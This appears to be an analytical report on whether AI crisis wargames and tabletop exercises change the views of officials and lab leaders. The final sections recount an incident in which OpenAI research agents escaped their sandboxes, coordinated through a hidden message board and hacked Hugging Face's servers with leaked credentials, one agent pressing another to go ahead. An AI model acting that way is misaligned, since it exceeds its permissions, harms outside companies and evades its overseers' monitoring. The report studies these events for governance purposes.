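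The crisis centres on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state publicly backs and funds. Criminals use it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The new model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring the developer it funds.

The officials had no agreed threshold at which a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. Somani and colleagues found a similar gap in companies' safety frameworks. The officials also had to rely on the developer's assessment of how dangerous FlowGPT was, because they had no independent way to judge it. Restraining the company meant admitting that the government had failed to govern its own project and accepting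 the political and economic damage, which is the start of a reputational lesson. The organisers built this embarrassment into the story, but it is a realistic problem to rehearse because governments do back national AI companies.

Afterwards, the officials' priorities included thresholds agreed in advance, reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure was, and their own technical staff to evaluate AI. They also wanted developers to share information routinely, and saw public funding and procurement as leverage to get them to do so. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

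A minister could conclude from the second turn that restraining a national company is pointless because a reckless competitor will release the same thing. Or the minister could conclude that only international rules would work, and the officials' priorities did include multilateral agreements that governments can activate quickly. But the organisers had decided that the competitor would appear, so the players did not learn how likely that was. Shamir and colleagues summarise issues and priorities from the discussions, but these findings do not measure whether any official's views on AI changed.

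### Racing in Intelligence Rising

RAND's exercises cover a week or so of a crisis, while Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game from Cambridge, covers years of competition and has a longer record. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reflect on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

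Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' moves together, sometimes with dice. The technology advances towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

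Companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it internally. When one side was about to win, the side that was behind often attacked it. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody often broke the agreement in secret. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

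That is the most striking result in any of these exercises, because many of the players already knew about the risks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI development or governance, and five took place at Effective Altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Knowing that a technology is dangerous evidently did not stop people from deploying it in a game. But the game had formal victory conditions, and players faced no real consequences for winning with an unsafe system. A chief executive would have much more to lose and to gain. Some teams did pause before reaching the most advanced systems, and the facilitators found that those games often went better.

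The designers also built some of the racing into the rules. Companies pull ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and teams benefit from collecting researchers, data and computing power. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players had thought. They later found this timetable more accurate than they had intended. Kristan Wheaton has warned that players absorb a game's underlying model, and a player who leaves this game believing that companies will always race has taken that belief partly from its rules.

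Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the same three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. The facilitators also compared notes between games, so their impressions were not independent. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on reports to clients and on memory, and some of those games had taken place nearly four years earlier.

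Players' ideas about other countries also shaped the outcomes. Teams playing China usually took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. But most players came from the United States and Europe, 21 of the games took place in Britain, and the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals are necessarily accurate. A visiting official who left reassured about Beijing might therefore have been relying only on the opinions of a group of British students.

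Few officials seem to have played the game in those years. The 38 games outside conferences were for university courses, training courses, student and academic groups, think tanks and other non-profit organisations, insurers and AI companies, with three under "other" and no category for government. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to take the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, and help them see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. But an official could also learn from the game that rivals break agreements and that the side in second place gets desperate.

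### The same game with a different cautious government

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, has a game that shows the effect of the premise more directly. Steven Adler, who played the AI system in one session, described a dozen people around a table, with each half-hour round covering a few months. The roles included the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one player represented the entire AI safety community. The AI became more capable with every round. Dice rolls determined its values, and in Adler's session it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity when the two conflicted.

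Another player has published an account of playing two versions. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, while the companies, Europe and the other human players behaved roughly as people would expect, and the AIs won easily.

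The player's explanation is about bargaining power. In the first version, the United States was ahead and China would probably lose the race without a deal, so China would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid of opposing the Americans. In the second version, the United States was ahead and did not fear losing control, so China had nothing to offer it, even if China was more careful about safety.

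Two games are very little evidence. If the humans and the AIs had an even chance in both versions, each side would win one game half the time. The AI's goals were also drawn at random from a set that included both harmless and dangerous ones, so luck may have contributed. In the second game, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for blatant misbehaviour. One person involved in the game thought that China could have played more boldly, although it had only about nine months before AI far more capable than people arrived. The AIs also gained control largely through persuasion, and the player was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive.

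The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for anyone who wants leaders to play. An American official who played the first version might conclude that a pause can work if Washington leads it, while one who played the second might conclude that pauses fail, or that caution is for countries that are losing. The two lessons are compatible, but an official who played once would see only one of them and could easily mistake a feature of the script for a fact about AI.

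### What the organisers recorded

Evidence that exercises change leaders' minds would have to show that a particular leader held one view before playing, held a different view afterwards and still held the new view months later. Ideally, it would also show a decision that resulted from the change. The organisers did not collect this evidence.

| Exercise | Who played | What the scenario or rules fixed | What the published account is based on |
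|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | 50 people, 17 of them current or former officials | AI agents had already escaped | Notes on the discussion, which RAND analysts reviewed |
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | Experienced policymakers | China had begun a crash programme | The players' discussions and recommendations |
| European exercises, 3 runs | Fifteen to twenty senior officials in each | Criminals misused a state-backed model, and an open competitor appeared | Issues and priorities from the discussions |
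| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Mostly students, researchers, and staff of think tanks and companies | Teams competed for advanced AI under victory conditions | Facilitators' reflections, with written records for 17 games |
| AI Futures game, 2 versions | Undisclosed | Which government was cautious | One player's account |

RAND comes closest to measuring whether players' views change when the facilitator asks them, at the end of the second turn, to reconsider their first decisions. But players can change a decision because the scenario has changed. A player who wanted to confront China in the first turn may sensibly choose to cooperate in the second, after learning that China was not responsible, and still believe, as they did before the exercise, that an AI system would never escape human control.

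The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that players' beliefs changed, sometimes a lot. They noticed that conversation usually moved from privacy, disinformation and bias in the early turns to catastrophic risks in the later ones. But the AI in the game gets more powerful as the game goes on, so this shift would probably have happened even if nobody's beliefs about the real world had changed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that these were impressions formed during and just after the games, and said that a separate study using surveys and interviews was under way.

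The clearest reports of changed views are the facilitators' accounts of their own. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. Few American officials would want their colleagues to reach that second conclusion. Each facilitator had run between 15 and 20 games over several years, during which ChatGPT appeared and AI advanced rapidly outside the games as well. An official who plays for two hours gets a small fraction of that exposure.

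RAND's players were also probably easier to interest in AI than the average minister. Smith and colleagues first invited officials whose offices worked on AI policy or national security, then added people whom invitees recommended or who had already shown an interest in AI. Like the World Climate players who started out most concerned, they may have had little left to learn about how serious the subject was.

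Confidentiality makes any later effect of these exercises harder to trace. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About thirty people attended, including security and intelligence officials. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* says they met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. The player who described the two AI Futures games followed the same rule and did not reveal even their own role. The rule partly answers Lincoln Bloomfield's objection that a leader's choices in a game might leak. But if one of the Ottawa officials later drafted a shutdown law or a bigger AI budget, nobody outside the room could connect it to what they had said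 there.

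## AI crisis exercises with company executives

Executives at AI companies rehearse disasters too, but publish far less about it than RAND does. The public accounts come mainly from journalists, the US Army and think tanks, and few describe a decision about stopping an AI system.

### Planning for the aftermath

On 9 October 2026 Curi reported in Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal testing environment, or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for a model already on the market. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major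 event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027.

The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut AI down. They expected this to be difficult because many members of Congress don't understand the technology, the economy now depends heavily on AI construction, and anyone can already download capable models. The companies are mainly educating members of Congress. Executives know that no regulation can pass at the moment, but they want to influence the laws Washington considers after the first disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

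Preparing for blame and for legislators is almost by definition a lesson about reputation. That is an odd lesson to draw from agents escaping an internal test, because one of the companies doing the planning would have lost control of its own AI. A lab that takes this possibility seriously could rehearse its own shutdown procedure.

Fear of legislators might still make a company more careful. Stephen Downes-Martin wanted games that made players feel the personal consequences of failure, and these executives seem to have arrived at something similar without an outside organiser. An executive who expects the first disaster to bring a ban has a strong commercial reason to prevent it, though another might decide it is cheaper to prepare a bill that favours the company. Curi found some industry support for a law requiring a kill switch on advanced AI, a cautious measure, though experts doubt anyone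 could turn off all AI systems.

Curi names no players and describes no exercise, so "top executives" could mean the chief executives or their heads of policy. Readers also can't tell whether the planning changed anyone's mind. The companies already had reasons to court Congress, so they may have brought that priority to the planning rather than learned it there. They may also rehearse shutdowns without telling reporters, and OpenAI's "range" of scenarios could include shutdowns.

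### Fourteen executives at the Pentagon

The US Army held a half-day exercise, AI TTX 2.0, at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. It brought together 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, helped design and moderate the exercise.

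The scenario was set in 2027, after a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyberwar. An adversary was using AI to attack Army networks in repeated waves, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could give its defenders an advantage, and how to protect a mix of old and new networks.

The Army called the event a tabletop exercise, but it worked more like a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The executives advised the Army on its problem but, unlike RAND's players, did not have to make a decision and then deal with its consequences in the next turn.

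Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points afterwards, none of which was a product. He told reporters the most important was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. His staff began working on a scale that would let agents act with less human involvement as the threat grew. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the appetite for risk might differ between conflict and peacetime. The Army also planned to try some of the executives' suggested tools within 30 to 90 days.

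Letting the Army's own agents act more freely is a hawkish lesson, but it may also be correct. Suppose an AI agent raises an alarm and a person needs time to check it. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the extra damage a real attack does while the agent waits for approval, and F the cost of reacting to a false alarm, for instance by cutting off a healthy network. Letting the agent act at once is better when

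p × L > (1 − p) × F.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting when an alarm is real causes a loss (L) of 100, and acting on a false alarm causes a loss (F) of 10. In peacetime, if 5% of alarms are real, the average loss is 5 from waiting and 9.5 from acting, so the agent should wait. In a war, if 20% are real, the average loss is 20 from waiting and 8 from acting, so the agent should act. A sliding scale like Eubank's follows fairly directly from this.

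But the calculation omits the possibility that an enemy takes over the agent, or that the agent does something its operators never wanted. If letting the agent act alone carries a 1% chance per alarm of damage worth 1,500, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the 12 that the Army gains by not waiting. The decision then depends on the probability of such a failure, which the Army's scenario gave nobody any reason to estimate because all the dangerous AI in it belonged to the enemy.

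The Army also wanted this kind of result. Its own account says the event was meant "to accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense", and several of the executives worked for companies that sell such tools. The finding may still be right. Human defenders may be too slow, and the general took away 19 notes about people, organisation and policy, so the discussion evidently went beyond a sales pitch. But the exercise was a poor test of whether agents should have more autonomy, because the organisers included nothing that could go wrong with giving it to them. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) gives one reason to include such risks, which is that AI can bring nuclear powers close to war without any laboratory losing control of a model.

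An earlier Army event is closer to the proposal in one respect, because chief executives attended. In September 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 of them, whose companies had a combined value of more than $15 trillion. The event led to Project ARIA, a programme to get AI models to front-line units, automate parts of budgeting and manage supply chains. Nothing in the Army's description suggests that loss of control came up. Still, the event weakens the objection that chief executives are too busy to come. They came when the Army secretary invited them, although the prospect of Army business may have helped.

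### The lab in the story

Government exercises that involve AI companies go back at least to 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* called it the first on that subject. Dozens of AI experts and cyber defence agencies from several countries spent four hours on how government and industry should share information and coordinate when an AI system is attacked or used in an attack. CISA planned to use the results in a playbook for working together on such incidents. Participants were rehearsing their response, and nobody claimed that the exercise would change how they felt about AI.

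On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held an exercise in Washington about a crisis at a frontier AI lab. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first heard about its research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at the lab. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. They had to judge how far to trust the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, and how to contain whatever had happened.

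The institute mentions only government roles, including the CIA, the State Department and China, and doesn't mention anybody playing the lab. If nobody did, the exercise lacked the people who would know most about the model and could switch it off soonest. The European officials who had to rely on FlowGPT's developer for an assessment had the same problem, but a developer whose answers a facilitator makes up is easier to deal with than a chief executive with lawyers and investors.

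Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and that it seemed impossible to write a plan covering all of them. Paul Bracken reported that Caspar Weinberger drew a similar conclusion from Proud Prophet, that the government was unprepared. Huang's account dates from the time of the exercise, but he is one person whom the organisers chose to quote. News about Chinese AGI might have pushed players towards racing, as the premise of RAND's Two Moonshots seems to have done, but the institute does not describe what the teams decided.

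RAND has also run Business and Civil Society exercises, in which players took the roles of business and civil society leaders and dealt with problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a summary posted on a discussion site. Sytsma's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) gives RAND's fuller results, combining this scenario with one about an economic crisis. RAND ran 26 games across the two scenarios between April 2025 and May 2026.

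The players came from government, business and civil society, and may not have played the roles they hold in real life. A chief executive, for example, may have played a charity director. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope. That is a serious concern, but mostly one for governments to address, and a company head who played could agree with it completely without changing how the company trains its models.

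In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) consider what companies themselves could do, drawing on five RAND exercises, interviews with people in business and civil society, and earlier research. They suggest that frontier developers and cloud providers could have a separate staff for AI risk, formal routes for passing warnings to senior management, and written arguments for why a system is safe. A smaller company that only uses AI could start with a named executive in charge, a list of its AI uses, and a way for people to override the system where mistakes matter.

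These are cautious lessons, and a company could rehearse most of them. But it isn't clear how much the exercises contributed, because the interviews or the literature could have produced the same list. The advice on overrides is also in some tension with the Army's. An agent that acts without approval can in principle still have an override, but if it works much faster than people do, the damage may be complete before anyone uses it. Generals and lab executives could confront that conflict directly in a joint exercise.

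### Thirty years of simulated cyber disaster

*The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026), a newsletter essay about Curi's report, criticizes the executives' planning. Lawson argues that the AI companies are repeating a failed script from thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless the story frightens politicians into acting sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's rehearsals of the disaster as evidence that it is coming. Lawson calls such scenarios useful fictions that companies tell to a chosen audience, in this case Congress, and says that appeals to fear often backfire.

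Lawson traces the script through RAND, which adopted the phrase "the day after" in the 1990s for a series of cyberwar exercises. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes such work for the Pentagon, done after the defence secretary set up a board on the subject in January 1995. In a 1996 RAND scenario, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far. RAND's current AGI games still use the "Day After" name.

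Lawson, a critic of simulated catastrophe, also repeats the popular account that the film *The Day After* helped change Reagan's views on nuclear war, and writes that Reagan claimed this in his diary. Reagan wrote there that the film depressed him, but not that it changed his views.

Lawson himself agrees that contingency planning is important, and notes that political scientists have been turning wargames into a more systematic method. A scenario can also be a bad forecast and still leave its players better prepared. The US Naval War College's game Defend Forward put leaders from finance and energy companies on teams alongside government leaders, according to ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security*. Jacquelyn Schneider, whose team designed the game, wanted to see how the companies' and the government's separate response plans would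 interact and where they would conflict. If a bank and a government agency find that each expects the other to make the first call, they can fix that even if the attack in the scenario never happens.

AI may also have changed the facts that made the old stories wrong. Curi describes an attacker, allegedly a hacker from China, who used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, with reported breaches at two banks. The attacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell the data. A theft like this by one person does far less harm than a national blackout would, but it gives planners a better reason to worry than an invented scenario does.

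Lawson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the activity that Curi reported and less to exercises like CISA's or Schneider's. When a company invents a disaster and uses it to brief the legislators who might regulate the company, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the disaster is likely. Such exercises would be more credible if the companies said what they had changed in their own laboratories as a result. Even a sincere exercise does not guarantee better preparation, as Britain's Exercise Cygnus showed.

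### Whether a lab head has ever played

No public account appears to name the head of a frontier lab as a player in a loss-of-control exercise. The nearest candidate is a December retreat that RAND held with Sunnylands, a conference estate in California. The year was probably 2024, since one aim was to pass information between an outgoing and an incoming US administration. Senior national security officials from both parties attended, along with "top technology executives from large and small AI organizations", academics and think tank leaders. The two days of discussion included a simulation and a crisis exercise. Sunnylands names none of the executives and does not describe the scenario, so the exercise may have been about something other than loss of control, such as a war over Taiwan or a stolen model. It listed the results as a research agenda, a network of people with a better understanding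 of the problem, and an exchange of information between the administrations.

Other RAND sessions may also have included company executives. Girven said RAND's players included industry leaders but named none. But the players in Robot Insurgency were advising a president, so even a lab head who took part would have played a presidential adviser rather than a company head. OpenAI sent a cybersecurity executive to the Army's April exercise to discuss an enemy's attack.

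The lack of public reports is weak evidence that lab heads have not played, because companies have good reasons to keep such sessions private, such as antitrust law and the risk of disclosure in court. The teams in OpenAI's preparedness exercises could include Sam Altman, or nobody more senior than the head of security.

The lack of public accounts is slightly better evidence about whether exercises convert leaders, because converted leaders make good stories and the heads of these companies often talk about AI risk in public. If a simulation had persuaded one of them to stop racing and favor restraint, the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development would have been an obvious occasion to mention it. A company head who had instead concluded from an exercise that the company must never stop first would have had good reason to keep quiet.

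## Where the comparison between nuclear and AI leaders holds and fails

The fourth premise is that simulated AI catastrophes would affect lab heads and officials as simulated nuclear war supposedly affected Cold War leaders. Without any lab head's own experience to go on, this premise depends on how similar the two groups' situations are. Even if the Cold War conversions all happened as told, lab heads differ from presidents in what they know, what they can decide and what they stand to gain. The simulations can also now be compared with a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, and the people in charge had to respond.

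### How much the scenario writer has to invent

The briefers who estimated in 1982 that a Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans could draw on decades of measurements of blast, heat and radiation. Nobody has comparable measurements for a loss of control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, call it a "hypothetical state". They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a national priority, but they don't offer 5% as an estimate. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) asks which scenarios could make the arrival of AGI go very badly. Even Dario Amodei, who thinks the danger is real and close, acknowledges in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that there are plenty of ways his concerns could turn out to be moot.

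Whoever writes an AI scenario therefore determines much of its conclusion. In the AI Futures Project's game, changing which government was cautious turned an easy win for the humans into an easy win for the AIs. Nuclear planners had less freedom, although General Danilevich's colleagues made nuclear war look more acceptable by adjusting their models.

Nuclear exercises differ from AI exercises less than it first appears, because no one could use physics to predict whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited or whether an enemy would believe a hotline message. Proud Prophet was useful because it explored those questions, and its umpires also had to rely on judgment. Still, a Cold War leader who doubted the scenario for how the war began could be frightened by its effects, while a lab head can doubt both how the AI escapes and what it does next.

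### Who is able to stop

A US president needs nobody else's agreement to refuse to launch nuclear weapons, but a lab head who stops training a model can't stop a rival from training a similar one. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, say that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also cites the fear of losing to China and the amount of money at stake, with about 40% of the US stock market tied to AI.

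Frightening one chief executive may change little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose two labs each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster this year. If one pauses, its risk falls to zero, but the other hurries to take the lead and its risk rises to 9%. The pause therefore lowers the total risk only from about 10% to 9%. If a disaster would do 100 units of damage, the pause prevents 1 unit on average, which isn't enough to justify it if the lab loses 3 units by pausing. An exercise that doubles the executive's estimate of the damage raises the benefit to 2 units, which is still less than the loss. A pause that binds both labs prevents about 10 units, so even an executive who has never taken part in an exercise would have good reason to accept it.

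In this example the obstacle is the lack of an agreement, not disbelief, and the nuclear comparison holds quite well. Cold War leaders could hold their fire alone, but cutting their arsenals usually meant negotiating with an opponent and checking that the opponent complied. Some of the experts in Nolan's article want an AI deal modelled on nuclear arms control for the same reason. If exercises helped Cold War leaders at all, the closest parallel for lab heads is therefore probably the decision to negotiate, which also needed a willing partner.

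The example changes when the danger comes from a lab's own carelessness. If better monitoring cut the lab's own risk from 5% to 1% without slowing it enough for the rival to react, it would save 4 units and be worth doing immediately. A lab head has roughly as much freedom as a president to decide such matters, including who watches the models during testing and who may switch them off.

Governments also control part of the decision. In the two months before the July statement, according to Nolan, the Trump administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Officials can therefore impose a stop that no chief executive would choose alone, which is a reason to include officials in the exercises.

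### Fear and revenue

Unlike a president, whose income does not depend on building warheads, the head of an AI lab runs a company whose value depends on the technology that an exercise would teach them to fear. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive in that position has a strong motive to conclude that the exercise's scenario was unrealistic.

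Financial interests also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a chief executive who sounds more alarmed after an exercise has really changed their mind. Warnings about dangerous AI reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* points out. But the warnings may be honest, and they also hurt business by frightening the voters and customers the companies need.

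Even leaders who sincerely fear AI tend to propose remedies that suit their own companies. In July 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing, a crackdown on companies that copy other firms' models by training on their output, and a ban on selling powerful chips to China. Sam Altman wanted the labs to set up independent organisations to evaluate one another's safety. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, argues that both plans protect established companies, Amodei's by imposing costs that small rivals can't absorb and Altman's by keeping oversight inside the industry. Both plans could still be good. But Amodei's combines cautious testing rules with a partly hawkish chip ban, so an organiser who counted him as converted to restraint would record only part of his position.

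### Leaders who already say the risk is grave

Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before Ivy League 82, and many lab heads held their stated views about AI long before anyone suggested that they should play in an exercise. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An exercise whose message is that AI could be catastrophic would repeat a warning these men have already signed.

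Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology report that policymakers are generally unaware of what loss of control is, and that the institute's two tabletop exercises confirmed a gap between policymakers and people in the labs. In the World Climate studies, nearly all the gain came from participants who were least concerned at the start. If AI exercises work similarly, the fourth premise is more likely to hold for ministers than for chief executives.

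An advocate can reply that people can state a belief without feeling it, and Altman's record is good evidence for this. In the year he signed the extinction statement, he also dismissed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development as lacking technical nuance. His remark is compatible with his signature, but it shows how little a signature commits anyone to. He later called the July 2026 attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and said the industry might have to pace AI development. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar distinction, writing that racing forward at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the ..." (quoted in Willison 2026).

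The reply shows that a leader can say the right things for eleven years and still not have fully felt them. It doesn't show that a two-hour meeting would produce that feeling, because Altman's came from a real attack by his own company's models. The feeling also doesn't determine what a leader will do. In the same passage, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. In an interview published within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Altman called superintelligent AI "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), although he may have recorded it before the disclosure.

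### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of these had no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach one shared service for installing software, and agents discovered they could use it to leave messages for each other and connect to the internet.

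An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out. The leaders who responded did not realise that the message board existed or understand what it meant. Their staff closed the security holes they could see, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

By 8 July the agents had a message board and internet access again. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for help elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed by accident, shared them, and used previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers. One agent reasoned that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents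 refused to take part.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected and contained the intrusion but did not know which model had carried it out. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and by then agents were also gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day.

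Once OpenAI's staff knew about the agents, they could shut them down. That puts the incident at the mild end of loss of control, probably what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. But OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week, and could not shut the agents down until it did.

The problem here was mostly a lack of procedure. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although it improved that version with hindsight. The team that saw the warning signs in May had no clear rule for passing them on. A more frightened chief executive would have received the information sooner only if fear had already led him to set up such a rule.

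Disbelief may have contributed too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer pressed Brockman on why a company that had warned for months about AI hacking had not used its models to test its own sandbox. Brockman answered that OpenAI had built a more secure sandbox early in the year, that earlier models would have found much less, and that there had since been "a cultural change in a lot of ways". The need for that change suggests that some people at OpenAI believed in the danger but did not act as though it applied to them.

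### What the leaders did next

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), the company also began writing safety cases, which are arguments for why a system is safe, before any training run it expects to make its models much more capable.

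These are cautious lessons, and OpenAI paid for them. The 30-minute rule also weakens the argument that principals should play because a single leader may have to decide within hours whether to switch a system off. OpenAI has given the first decision to the staff on duty and eventually wants automatic shutdowns for the worst cases. The chief executive would still influence the decision to restart, which may be harder because it rarely has a deadline and all the commercial pressure favors restarting.

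The attack was one of two reasons OpenAI gave for the slowdown. The other was preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Several senior safety staff had also recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have gone without a pause. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman said the slowdown was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies develop AI responsibly, which is at least partly a reputational reason. The slowdown was also temporary, since OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards.

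Other leaders drew different conclusions from the same summer. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after somebody accidentally gave them internet access. In August the company said its safeguards, if it followed them, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. It had already withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Yet Anthropic had been the first lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in September Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that the companies could slow down together. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

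Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that safety would come from openness and broad access to AI. He had a practical reason. When his staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own computers. A scenario writer probably wouldn't have thought of that problem, but anybody preparing for a similar attack would want to know about it.

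Congress responded fastest. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission and cited the incident as an example. Among other things, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems.

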